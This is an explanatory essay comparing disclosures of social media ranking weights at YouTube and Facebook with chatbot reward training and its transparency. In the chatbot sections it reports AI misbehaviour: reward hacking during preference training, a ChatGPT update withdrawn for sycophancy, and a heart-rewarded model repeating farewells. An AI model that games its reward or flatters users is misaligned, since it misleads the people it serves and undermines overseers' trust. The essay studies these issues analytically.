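# What disclosures of social media ranking signals teach about making chatbot training rewards transparent

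## How feeds score posts and how chatbots learn from feedback

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform's software picks and orders separately for each user. The software orders posts by a score that adds up predictions of how likely that user is to like a post, reply to it, watch it to the end or report it. Scores are also used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. During training, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some of those scores are based on what users do, such as clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below an answer.

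For both feeds and chatbots, a company decides what counts as a good result, and outsiders rarely see the full decision. Feeds have a longer history of disclosure. YouTube has described changes to its signals, Facebook's internal documents have leaked, and Twitter (now X) has published code. Chatbot developers have started to describe their training rewards, and the experience with feeds may help in working out what to ask of them. This is difficult partly because the two mechanisms look so similar when described.

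### From candidate posts to a score

No platform has time to score every post for every user before a page loads. Software therefore gathers candidates first: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from elsewhere that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that this step can be crude, since it only has to select posts and not order them, and that it leaves a few hundred. A slower machine-learning model then goes through the candidates. For each one it estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions. The ranking formula turns the estimates into a single score:

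score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is its weight, the number the platform multiplies that probability by before adding. Each action in the sum is a ranking signal. Most signals measure engagement, meaning what users do on a service, such as clicking, liking, replying, watching or returning. Some feeds also use satisfaction signals, usually survey answers or a model's predictions of them, as evidence of whether a user valued what they saw. According to Narayanan, engagement dominates because platforms can measure it immediately for every post they show. They may care about revenue or about keeping people happy over years, but they have no good way to connect one ranking decision to such distant results.

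Engineers at several companies describe the same design. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts actions such as lingering on a post or commenting on it. The system combines the predictions using weights, and business rules then adjust the ranked list. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weighted sum as the formula behind Instagram's feed, but some of the predictions are amounts, such as expected seconds of viewing, and the live formula also multiplies certain groups of terms together. The description that X (2026) published alongside its feed code lists fifteen predicted actions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights and push a post down.

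Each weight is multiplied by the estimated chance that a particular user will react to a post in a given way, not by the number of reactions the post has already received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. If the model gives a user a 5% chance of liking the post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance of reporting it, the score for that user is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. For a second user whose estimated chance of reporting is 0.2%, with the other chances unchanged, the score is −0.05. Past likes and reports affect the score indirectly, because the model learns from them and may take a post's popularity as an input. Hertel and colleagues found that popularity figures improved their predictions of who would linger on a post, because a member's own history can't supply that information.

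A large weight doesn't make an action important by itself. In the example, a reply has ten times the weight of a like but contributes only twice as much, because replies are rarer. Predictions also vary from person to person. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habit, and the same weight on likes counts for more in the feed of someone who likes posts often. To correct for this, they kept the original prediction and added a second term, with its own weight, for how far the prediction for a post exceeds the viewer's usual rate (or the post's usual rate, or the level of the other candidates). Someone who knew Instagram's weights but not its predictions couldn't tell which posts would rank higher.

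Platforms choose weights and models largely by A/B testing, in which they give random groups of users different versions and compare what the groups do. LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% compared with the old one. Random assignment makes this good evidence about the outcome measured during the test, but Narayanan points to effects that it misses. A user may decide after six months that an app has done them no good, but most tests don't run that long. Harm to a society's politics also affects the comparison group, so the difference between the groups may not show it.

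### Training a chatbot on rewards

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two post-training steps for ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate each answer, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The developer repeats this second step over many prompts.

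A reward signal can be a plain rule where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. No such rule exists for qualities like helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people or a rubric would give. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built two reward models. For helpfulness, the developers collected 66,000 pairs of answers to the same question. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random positions, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the winning and losing answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A phrase like "trained on preferences" could easily hide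 the fact that a model, not people, made the helpfulness judgements in this case.

The Bradley–Terry model, a common approach to such pairs, gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. After training, r serves as a reward for answers that no judge has seen.

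User feedback can supply the training data instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on an answer. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. A feed's prediction model does nearly the same job, but the feed uses the estimate to choose among existing posts, while here the estimate changes what the chatbot writes.

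Developers usually want several things at once, and a common way to write the mixture is

R = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₘrₘ = Σ λⱼ × rⱼ

where rⱼ is the score an answer gets from reward signal j and λⱼ is the weight on that signal. The resemblance to the ranking formula is obvious, and it is somewhat misleading, because real training runs often depart from a simple sum. Guo and colleagues publish a sum of rewards for reasoning, general quality and consistent use of one language, with no separate weights. They also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps of the final stage, having found that longer exposure can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The length of exposure did some of the work that one might expect of a weight. Amazon researchers went further in this direction. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*,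 document fine-tuning followed by seven reinforcement learning stages in series, each with its own reward, and put the preference reward last because it is the easiest to game.

Even when a reward is a weighted sum, its weights may not produce the priorities they seem to express. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and credits each one according to how far its total reward lies from the group's average, divided by the group's spread. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, if one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same credit whether it earns one or both, because dividing by the spread removes the difference. *GDPO* also reports that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. One fix is to give the easy reward only when the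 hard one passes a threshold. A table of weights would omit this rule, even though it can matter more than any λ.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can train a reward model and so become one of the r's. This happened in an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which OpenAI withdrew within days for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Ratings can also influence which finished model users get. OpenAI gives new versions to a small number of users in A/B tests and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company could therefore truthfully report that it used no user ratings as rewards, even if it used them to choose which model to release.

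The heart experiment shows that changing a reward weight can change how a chatbot answers. Han and colleagues held the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights in effect divided up the training rather than combining three scores for one answer. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3, while scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, since people tend to leave hearts on friendly farewells, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. The 28% increase looks solid, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation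 treats every prompt as independent even though the test assigned versions by user.

### When the weights act

A ranking weight is used each time a feed loads. If Instagram's engineers change the formula, the next request uses the new one. Chen and colleagues report that engineers can ship a new term in hours and withdraw it just as fast. A chatbot's reward weight, λ, is used only in training, not when the chatbot answers a question. Its effect remains only in the trained model, mixed with the effects of the training data and every other reward, and setting λ to zero afterwards changes nothing until the developer trains the model again.

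An episode at OpenAI shows how hard such an effect can be to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with those words. The reward applied only to that personality, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it used the words more than its predecessor. Many of its fine-tuning examples contained them, and OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's own answers become training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the case can't fully separate the effect of reused answers from other effects of the original reward. Either way,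 a list of the personalities available that spring would not have revealed the cause.

Later training can also undo the effects of earlier training. In Chang and colleagues' multi-stage training, the coding-agent stage raised the score on a software repair test from 65.6 to 67.8, but the finished model scored 65.6 again. A difference that small may be noise, but all the stages adjust the same parameters, and nothing in the design preserves the gains from earlier rewards.

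This contrast has limits. Old ranking weights also leave traces, because a feed's prediction model learns from behaviour that earlier rankings helped to produce. And a chatbot developer can steer a finished model with standing instructions, as OpenAI did to suppress the goblins in its coding tool. Still, a feed uses its current ranking weights each time it scores posts, whereas a chatbot's reward weights were used earlier, when the model was trained.

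### Four checks on a disclosure

Whether a company discloses ranking weights or reward weights, an outsider can put four checks to what it publishes.

- Is it authentic? The material has to come from the company and from the system it purports to describe.
- Is it complete? For a feed, that means the signals, the weights, the prediction model and any rules that alter the score. For a chatbot it means the reward signals and how the developer made them, their weights, the prompts they applied to and the order of training.
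- Does it match the running system? A feed's formula has to be the one in use today, and a training record has to belong to the model that is answering users now.
- Does it show effects? Someone should be able to learn what the system does to what people see, or to how they behave, and not only how it computes a number.

The checks draw heavily on a second essay by Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, about the code that Twitter released in 2023. Twitter kept its weights separate from the code because engineers adjust them often, so it had to publish them separately. It withheld the trained models and the users' data on privacy grounds. Narayanan argues that finding out how users and the ranking system influence each other requires experiments, no matter how much code is released.

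The same release shows that a disclosure can pass a check for authenticity and still fail one for being up to date. Twitter published the code itself, so its authenticity was not in doubt. Elon Musk, the company's owner, had also pledged to keep it current, but Social Media Today later reported that the company never updated it. That was a slight exaggeration, since Narayanan noted one early change to the file of weights. The files remained an authentic record of Twitter's ranking in the spring of 2023 but became a poor guide to the live feed as it changed.

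## YouTube, 2012 to today: from watch time to satisfaction surveys

Unlike Twitter, YouTube has not released code. Since 2012 it has published blog posts, help pages and engineering papers that describe two changes in what it optimises for. YouTube first switched from favouring videos that attracted views to favouring videos that kept people watching. A few years later it started asking viewers whether they had valued what they watched.

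### From views to watch time

When YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. It later added personal suggestions and designed those to drive views too. In March 2012 it changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and in October it announced the same change for search.

YouTube had explained its reasons that August in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Counting views rewarded videos that drew clicks, whether or not anyone stayed to watch. The new target was the total time a viewer would spend on YouTube, across the next video and later ones. According to the post, more watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, and it gave creators more chances to earn revenue. YouTube was assuming that longer watching meant happier viewers, and it later added surveys because that isn't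 always true.

View counts are public, so outsiders could see this change happen. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported in 2012 that YouTube's total views, which had been growing every month, began to fall in January. Average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube later put the immediate drop in views at 20%. But Softpedia reported that total time on the site fell, while YouTube said in its August post that it rose at once. The drop in views also began two months before YouTube said it changed its suggestions. Outsiders could tell that something had changed, but not exactly when, or whether people were watching more overall.

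By 2016 YouTube's ranking model directly estimated the expected watch time each time the site showed someone a video, according to *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 people who see a misleading thumbnail click on it and leave after half a minute. That video averages 0.1 minutes per showing. If only 10 of every 100 people open another video, but watch for three minutes each, it averages 0.3 minutes and ranks higher. The final score was a simple function of expected watch time. Engineers kept adjusting that function after A/B tests, and the paper doesn't give it.

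### Surveys enter the feed

YouTube was already changing direction when that paper appeared. A spokeswoman later said the move to "focus on satisfaction" came in 2016. Reuters gave the first detailed account in November 2017, in a story that Arab News ran. Jim McFadden, a software engineer at YouTube, said the idea came to him after he watched some particularly good videos, including a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, and realised that nothing in YouTube's data recorded how much he had liked them. He also worried that many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights and makeup tutorials.

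YouTube was by then surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a recently watched video on a five-point scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The recommendation system used the answers to predict which videos people would rate "one of the best", and promoted them. YouTube gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people press those buttons for different reasons. According to Reuters, the main goal was still to maximise viewing time.

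The feature had gone live in January 2017, about ten months before the Reuters story, and no one had reported it. YouTube's switch to watch time had changed a public number, but giving survey answers more weight changes none, and the company released no satisfaction data about individual videos.

YouTube has also described these changes differently over time. In January 2019 it wrote that it had responded to clickbait "a few years ago" by focusing on satisfaction instead of views, using likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". The post doesn't mention that YouTube's stated remedy for clickbait in 2012 was watch time. YouTube had also changed what it counted as a measure of satisfaction, again including likes and dislikes, which it had played down in 2017.

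Three months later, Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (2019) that YouTube had added two internal metrics in the previous two years. One tracked total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention. Unnamed sources said that these metrics also affected search results, advertising and payments to video makers, and that YouTube had not decided how to define quality. The company declined to comment on the metrics and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

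### How valued watchtime works

YouTube gave its fullest explanation in September 2021, in a post by Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering. In the post, YouTube introduced "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. Judging by its name, the metric may be related to the one Bergen and Shaw had reported, but neither they nor Goodrow confirmed a connection. Goodrow gave a reason similar to McFadden's, that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

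YouTube first asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It also asks them why if the rating is low (one or two stars) or high (four or five). Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". For example, someone who watches a 10-minute video and gives it five stars, a 20-minute video and gives it three, and a 5-minute video and gives it four has 35 minutes of watch time but 15 minutes of valued watchtime. A three-star video adds no more valued watchtime than a one-star video.

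Viewers don't rate most of what they watch, so YouTube trains a model on the survey answers it has to predict how everyone else would have answered. It tests the predictions against answers kept out of the training data. A chatbot's reward model similarly predicts how people would rate responses they haven't rated.

The post doesn't explain how YouTube converts a prediction into minutes. If the model gives a 10-minute video a 60% chance of four or five stars, YouTube might count six minutes, count all ten, or treat the prediction as a separate signal.

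There is decent evidence that surveys add information beyond watch time. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, analysed more than two million survey responses from a commercial platform. People who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but those who finished the same share of an item often gave quite different ratings.

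### Who answers the survey

YouTube's post gives no response rate. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), by Christakopoulou, Traverse and other Google researchers, reports that users of a platform it doesn't name answered roughly 2% of the surveys they saw. (The 10% in the Reuters story is the share of users whom YouTube surveyed, not a response rate.) The platform may well be YouTube, but this is an inference from a later paper on YouTube's ranking, which takes its satisfaction metric from the 2021 study. That study has several of the same authors as the 2020 paper and reports the same response rate.

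A low response rate makes estimates noisy. Suppose YouTube surveys all 1,000 people who watch a video. Twenty answer, and 15 of them give four or five stars. The estimated satisfaction rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. More answers would narrow that margin, as would a model that learns from many similar videos.

Self-selection is a harder problem, because collecting more answers doesn't fix it. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that people were more likely to respond when they were satisfied. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 viewers were satisfied and 500 were not, and that 3% of the satisfied viewers answered but only 1% of the others did. YouTube would receive the same 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones as above, and would estimate that 75% of viewers were satisfied when only 50% were. With a million viewers, it would still estimate 75%.

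Inflated survey figures can change the order of the feed only if some videos' figures are inflated more than others. If a second video satisfied 60% of its viewers, and they answered at the same rate whether they liked it or not, its survey figure would be 60%. It would rank below the first video even though it satisfied more people. Bergen and Shaw describe how such differences can arise. A star's loyal fans give glowing answers, and viewers with a grievance have sent in negative ones in coordinated campaigns.

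The Google researchers tried to correct for self-selection. They trained a model to estimate each person's chance of responding from data on the viewer, the item and the context, and gave more weight to answers from people with a low estimated chance. In the example, suppose the satisfied viewers all subscribe to the channel and the others don't. The model could then learn that the two groups respond at rates of 3% and 1%. The 15 good answers would stand for 15 / 0.03 = 500 people and the 5 bad ones for 5 / 0.01 = 500, which gives the correct estimate of 50% satisfied. But if nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups, the model will give everyone a 2% chance of responding. Each answer will then stand for 50 people, and the estimate will stay at 75%.

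The correction can therefore remove only bias that the platform's data can predict. The researchers also capped the weights to stop a few rare answers from swinging the model, and they accept that this leaves some bias. Even so, in a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying viewing overall by the platform's own measures. Unsatisfying viewing fell most among users who rarely answer surveys, but rose slightly among those who answer most. *USM* (2024) describes a similar correction for surveys shown inside a feed. In A/B tests, the rates of sexual and inappropriate content measured by those surveys fell by 1.44% and 3.53%.

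YouTube's 2021 post mentions no such correction, and the accuracy check it describes would not detect the problem, because the answers YouTube holds back to test the model also come from people who chose to respond. A model that predicted 75% in the example would match those answers perfectly.

### How satisfaction and engagement combine

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, give the clearest public description of how YouTube's software put satisfaction and engagement together. Their system ranked the suggestions that appear beside a video. It predicted engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. It then combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand to do well on both. The paper doesn't print the formula, but a standard way to write a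 weighted product is

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

where each prediction p has its weight w as an exponent. This behaves differently from the weighted sum that many feeds use. In a sum, a long expected watch can make up for a very small chance of a good rating. In a product, one prediction close to zero can pull the whole score down. How strongly it does so depends on the weights, and the paper gives none of them.

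The published experiments don't fill this gap. A new model design raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07% over a smaller baseline. Enlarging the baseline to the same size, without the new design, raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the improvement in ratings may have come from size alone. Both measures went up, so YouTube didn't have to choose between them. An outsider would learn more about what the company values from a case where they conflicted, but the paper doesn't show whether YouTube would, for example, give up 1% of watch time for ratings that were 3% better.

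In a 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that YouTube has no set formula to publish, because the importance of each signal depends on the viewer. If someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate at one star, the system learns not to rely heavily on their shares. But a formula with the same weights for everyone would have much the same effect. The model would predict a high chance of sharing for every video shown to that viewer, so the prediction would have little effect on how the videos ranked. Personalized results therefore don't rule out a common formula, and two years earlier Google's engineers had described one with hand-tuned weights.

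By 2024 the objection was stronger. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that YouTube launched first on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. A small neural network of roughly 10,000 parameters learns how to combine the predictions. For each video, it estimates how likely the viewer is to click rather than leave, then multiplies this by how much more reward it expects if the viewer clicks than if they leave. The main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", which Wu, Chang and colleagues compare to a metric in the 2021 study by Christakopoulou and colleagues. In this design, YouTube's feed learns from a reward much as a chatbot does in post-training.

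Engineers treat other goals as constraints and set a minimum for each. The software then looks for weights that meet the minimums while changing the main reward as little as possible. It updates those weights as it retrains on the past few days of behaviour, so a published table of them would soon be out of date. The lasting decisions are how YouTube defines satisfaction, which other goals it protects and where it sets the minimums. Wu and colleagues describe the method in detail but don't name the other goals or give the minimums.

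They also found that priorities can shift even when the weights are fixed. In the earlier system, which used fixed weights, one change to the model's architecture moved a secondary goal by 13.15%. After YouTube introduced automatic weights, the same change moved it by 1.46%. An outsider with a complete, accurate list of the old weights could have seen no change in them while the balance between goals shifted considerably.

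These signals are hard to combine on other platforms too. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) still describes it as difficult to align scarce survey answers with far more plentiful behavioural data, especially in systems that keep learning while they run.

YouTube doesn't always rank by satisfaction either. In 2017 Goodrow acknowledged to Reuters that people report satisfaction with all sorts of things, and Reuters noted that a high rating for a video calling the moon landing a hoax would spread that video and others like it. In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" content, videos that come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge a sample, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. According to the 2021 post, watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers didn't subscribe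 to fell by 70% in the United States. A list of engagement and satisfaction weights would not include this rule, despite its large effect. The 70% figure relies on YouTube's own classification and data.

### Mozilla's test of the feedback buttons

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested part of the system from outside. *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed Mozilla's browser extension, and surveyed 2,757 participants about how much control they felt they had. The extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on video thumbnails. For volunteers who had agreed to take part in the research, Mozilla varied what the button sent to YouTube: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a removal from watch history or, for a control group, nothing.

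None of the four controls worked well. Mozilla found that, compared with giving no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from watch history prevented 29%, disliking prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* reported that YouTube rejected the findings on the grounds that Mozilla's method ignored how the controls work. Part of the dispute is about what the buttons are supposed to do. YouTube's help page says that marking a video "Not interested" helps to inform what to avoid recommending, but it doesn't specify how similar another video must be before the system avoids it. If the button applies only to the marked video, the system was working as YouTube intends in some of the failures Mozilla recorded, though a viewer could easily expect the button to do more.

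The control group makes this better evidence than a collection of complaints. But people who install an extension to report bad recommendations are unlikely to be typical users, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. The study also covers only negative feedback. A similar test of survey answers would be much harder to run without YouTube's help, because the company decides who gets a satisfaction survey and about which video, while anyone can press "Dislike" as often as an experiment requires.

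### What outsiders can check now

YouTube's recent statements emphasise viewer satisfaction. In an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, YouTube's head of growth and discovery, named likes, dislikes and survey responses as evidence of how viewers feel about the time they spend watching. He added that large language models now help the system identify what a video is like. As of February 2026, YouTube told video makers that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. This fits the objective Wu and colleagues describe.

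This material comes from YouTube and its engineers, so its authenticity isn't in doubt. Outsiders can confirm that the surveys exist, because viewers receive them, but not how much the answers count. In March 2026 YouTube listed eight primary signals on a help page, with watch history first and satisfaction surveys last. It gave no weights and didn't say whether the order meant anything.

Even if YouTube promised to rank by valued watchtime alone, readers wouldn't know how much the surveys affect the feed. In the 2020 study, most survey answers were favourable. If YouTube's model likewise predicts four or five stars for nearly everything people watch, valued watchtime will be almost the same as watch time, and ranking by either would produce much the same feed. If the model predicts lower ratings more often, the feeds could differ a great deal. YouTube's accounts don't include the share of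 viewing time that counts as valued, which would help to show which is the case.

It is also hard to tell how well the descriptions match the system now running. According to the March 2026 page, the system learns from "over 80 billion" signals a day, the same figure as in 2021, though the same sentence describes the system as constantly evolving. Anyone with an account can easily test some claims, such as the page's statement that someone who turns off watch history and has little earlier history will see a home page without recommendations. Users can't test claims about weights and predictions this way.

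YouTube has disclosed least about how its ranking affects viewers. It has reported individual results, such as the fall in viewing of borderline content, but it hasn't published a series of survey ratings over time. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether viewers have become more satisfied after roughly a decade of ranking for satisfaction.

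## Facebook, 2017 to 2021: the leaked engagement weights

Facebook's weights became public through a leak by Frances Haugen, a product manager who left the company in May 2021. She disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave Congress a redacted set. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on the documents that September, and a consortium of 17 news organisations then obtained the redacted versions. The Facebook Papers, as the press called them, contain two kinds of information that YouTube has never published: the numerical weight of each user action, and the results of Facebook's own tests of changing those weights.

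### Meaningful social interactions

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that got friends and relatives to interact. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive found in the leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had for years been writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. In an internal training video, one employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

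The new target was a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gave points for each thing people did in response to a post. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's report for CNN, takes the point values for the first half of 2018 from an internal note dated 21 December 2017.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
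| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A photo or video was enough to make a message or reshare significant. Facebook could multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, for example 0.5 if they belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. A stranger's significant comment would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times as much as a friend's like if interactions between friends counted in full. Twitter's 2023 formula also weighted replies far above likes.

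MSI counted interactions after they happened, and Facebook used it to judge whether the feed was succeeding. The software that ordered the feed had to predict those interactions and could add other terms and rules, so these points are not quite the weights of a ranking formula. The leak therefore revealed most clearly what Facebook was trying to increase.

Facebook decided on the new goal in November 2017, and the team had just over a month to set the points. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". The main finding was that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The team also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in return.

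The survey supports the multipliers for closeness better than it supports the points. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare without text got five times as many points as a like, and one with enough text got 30 times as many. The experiments with extra feedback measured what makes people post more, which was the company's business problem, rather than what people find meaningful. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the work looked limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on "a significant amount of internal and external research" and that the company had run three tests of it before launch. She also said MSI was not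 a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account.

### What happened after the change

MSI did much of what the business wanted. Hagey and Horwitz describe tests from August 2018 in which time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. An internal note from November 2019 called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, and listed time spent looking at the News Feed among the metrics that had risen. The two accounts may differ on time spent because they use different measures or cover different months.

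MSI's benefits were uneven and didn't last. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was mixing in more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits. Users' opinions were a worse sign, because Facebook had defended MSI with a survey. When data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

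Publishers and politicians complained that the new feed rewarded anger. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its own posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Peretti and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook for what they published, but Facebook's data gave them some support. A memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that an analysis of 13 other popular publishers and domains showed the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. The memo doesn't show how much of this effect came from MSI, since negative comments may have gone with more clicks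 under the old formula too.

The evidence is better for one component, which staff called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

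An undated internal Facebook plan gives one reason why the narrow version wasn't enough. Its author proposed removing the downstream prediction for all content because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries that Facebook considered at risk. A rule that applied only to posts classified as civic would therefore have less effect in those countries.

### The angry reaction

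The best-known number in the leak is the weight on the "angry" emoji. While preparing MSI, the team planned to count each of the five newer reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort than pressing "like" and shows stronger feeling. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces an employee's question about whether this would lead to "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". A colleague answered that it was possible.

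The angry reaction's weight then fell in steps, though accounts of the first step conflict. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* says Facebook cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and left the others at five. But Metz found that all reactions still had the same weight in December 2019, and an internal report from that month listed the angry reaction at four. The two accounts could both be right about the angry reaction's weight if Facebook had lowered all the reactions together. In January 2020 the company decided that reactions should count for less but stay equal, since some staff were wary of judging one emotion against another. This decision probably brought the angry reaction down to 1.5, its weight before the last cut.

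On 31 July 2020 staff made a final proposal to set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. They had also considered 0.5 and had asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable". Facebook announced the change internally on 15 September and planned to make it around 1 October. "Love" went to two points, while "haha" and "wow" kept a smaller weight, which has been reported as either 1 or 1.5.

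In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A study that November found a similar pattern for "haha" and "wow" reactions on civic and health posts. A later internal report found that the more "haha" reactions a civic post had, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy or good for their community. If Facebook had considered only the correlation with bad content, it should probably have cut the weight of "haha" to zero too.

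After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Nieman Lab concludes that there had been no trade-off. That is a fair reading of this one change, but I would not generalize far from it.

The last cut to the weight on "angry" started from 1.5 points rather than five, and "angry" was the least used emoji reaction. The same overhaul raised the weight on "love" and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes, unless the data scientists tested the change to "angry" alone. The result doesn't show that Facebook could have lowered the 30 points for comments with as little downside.

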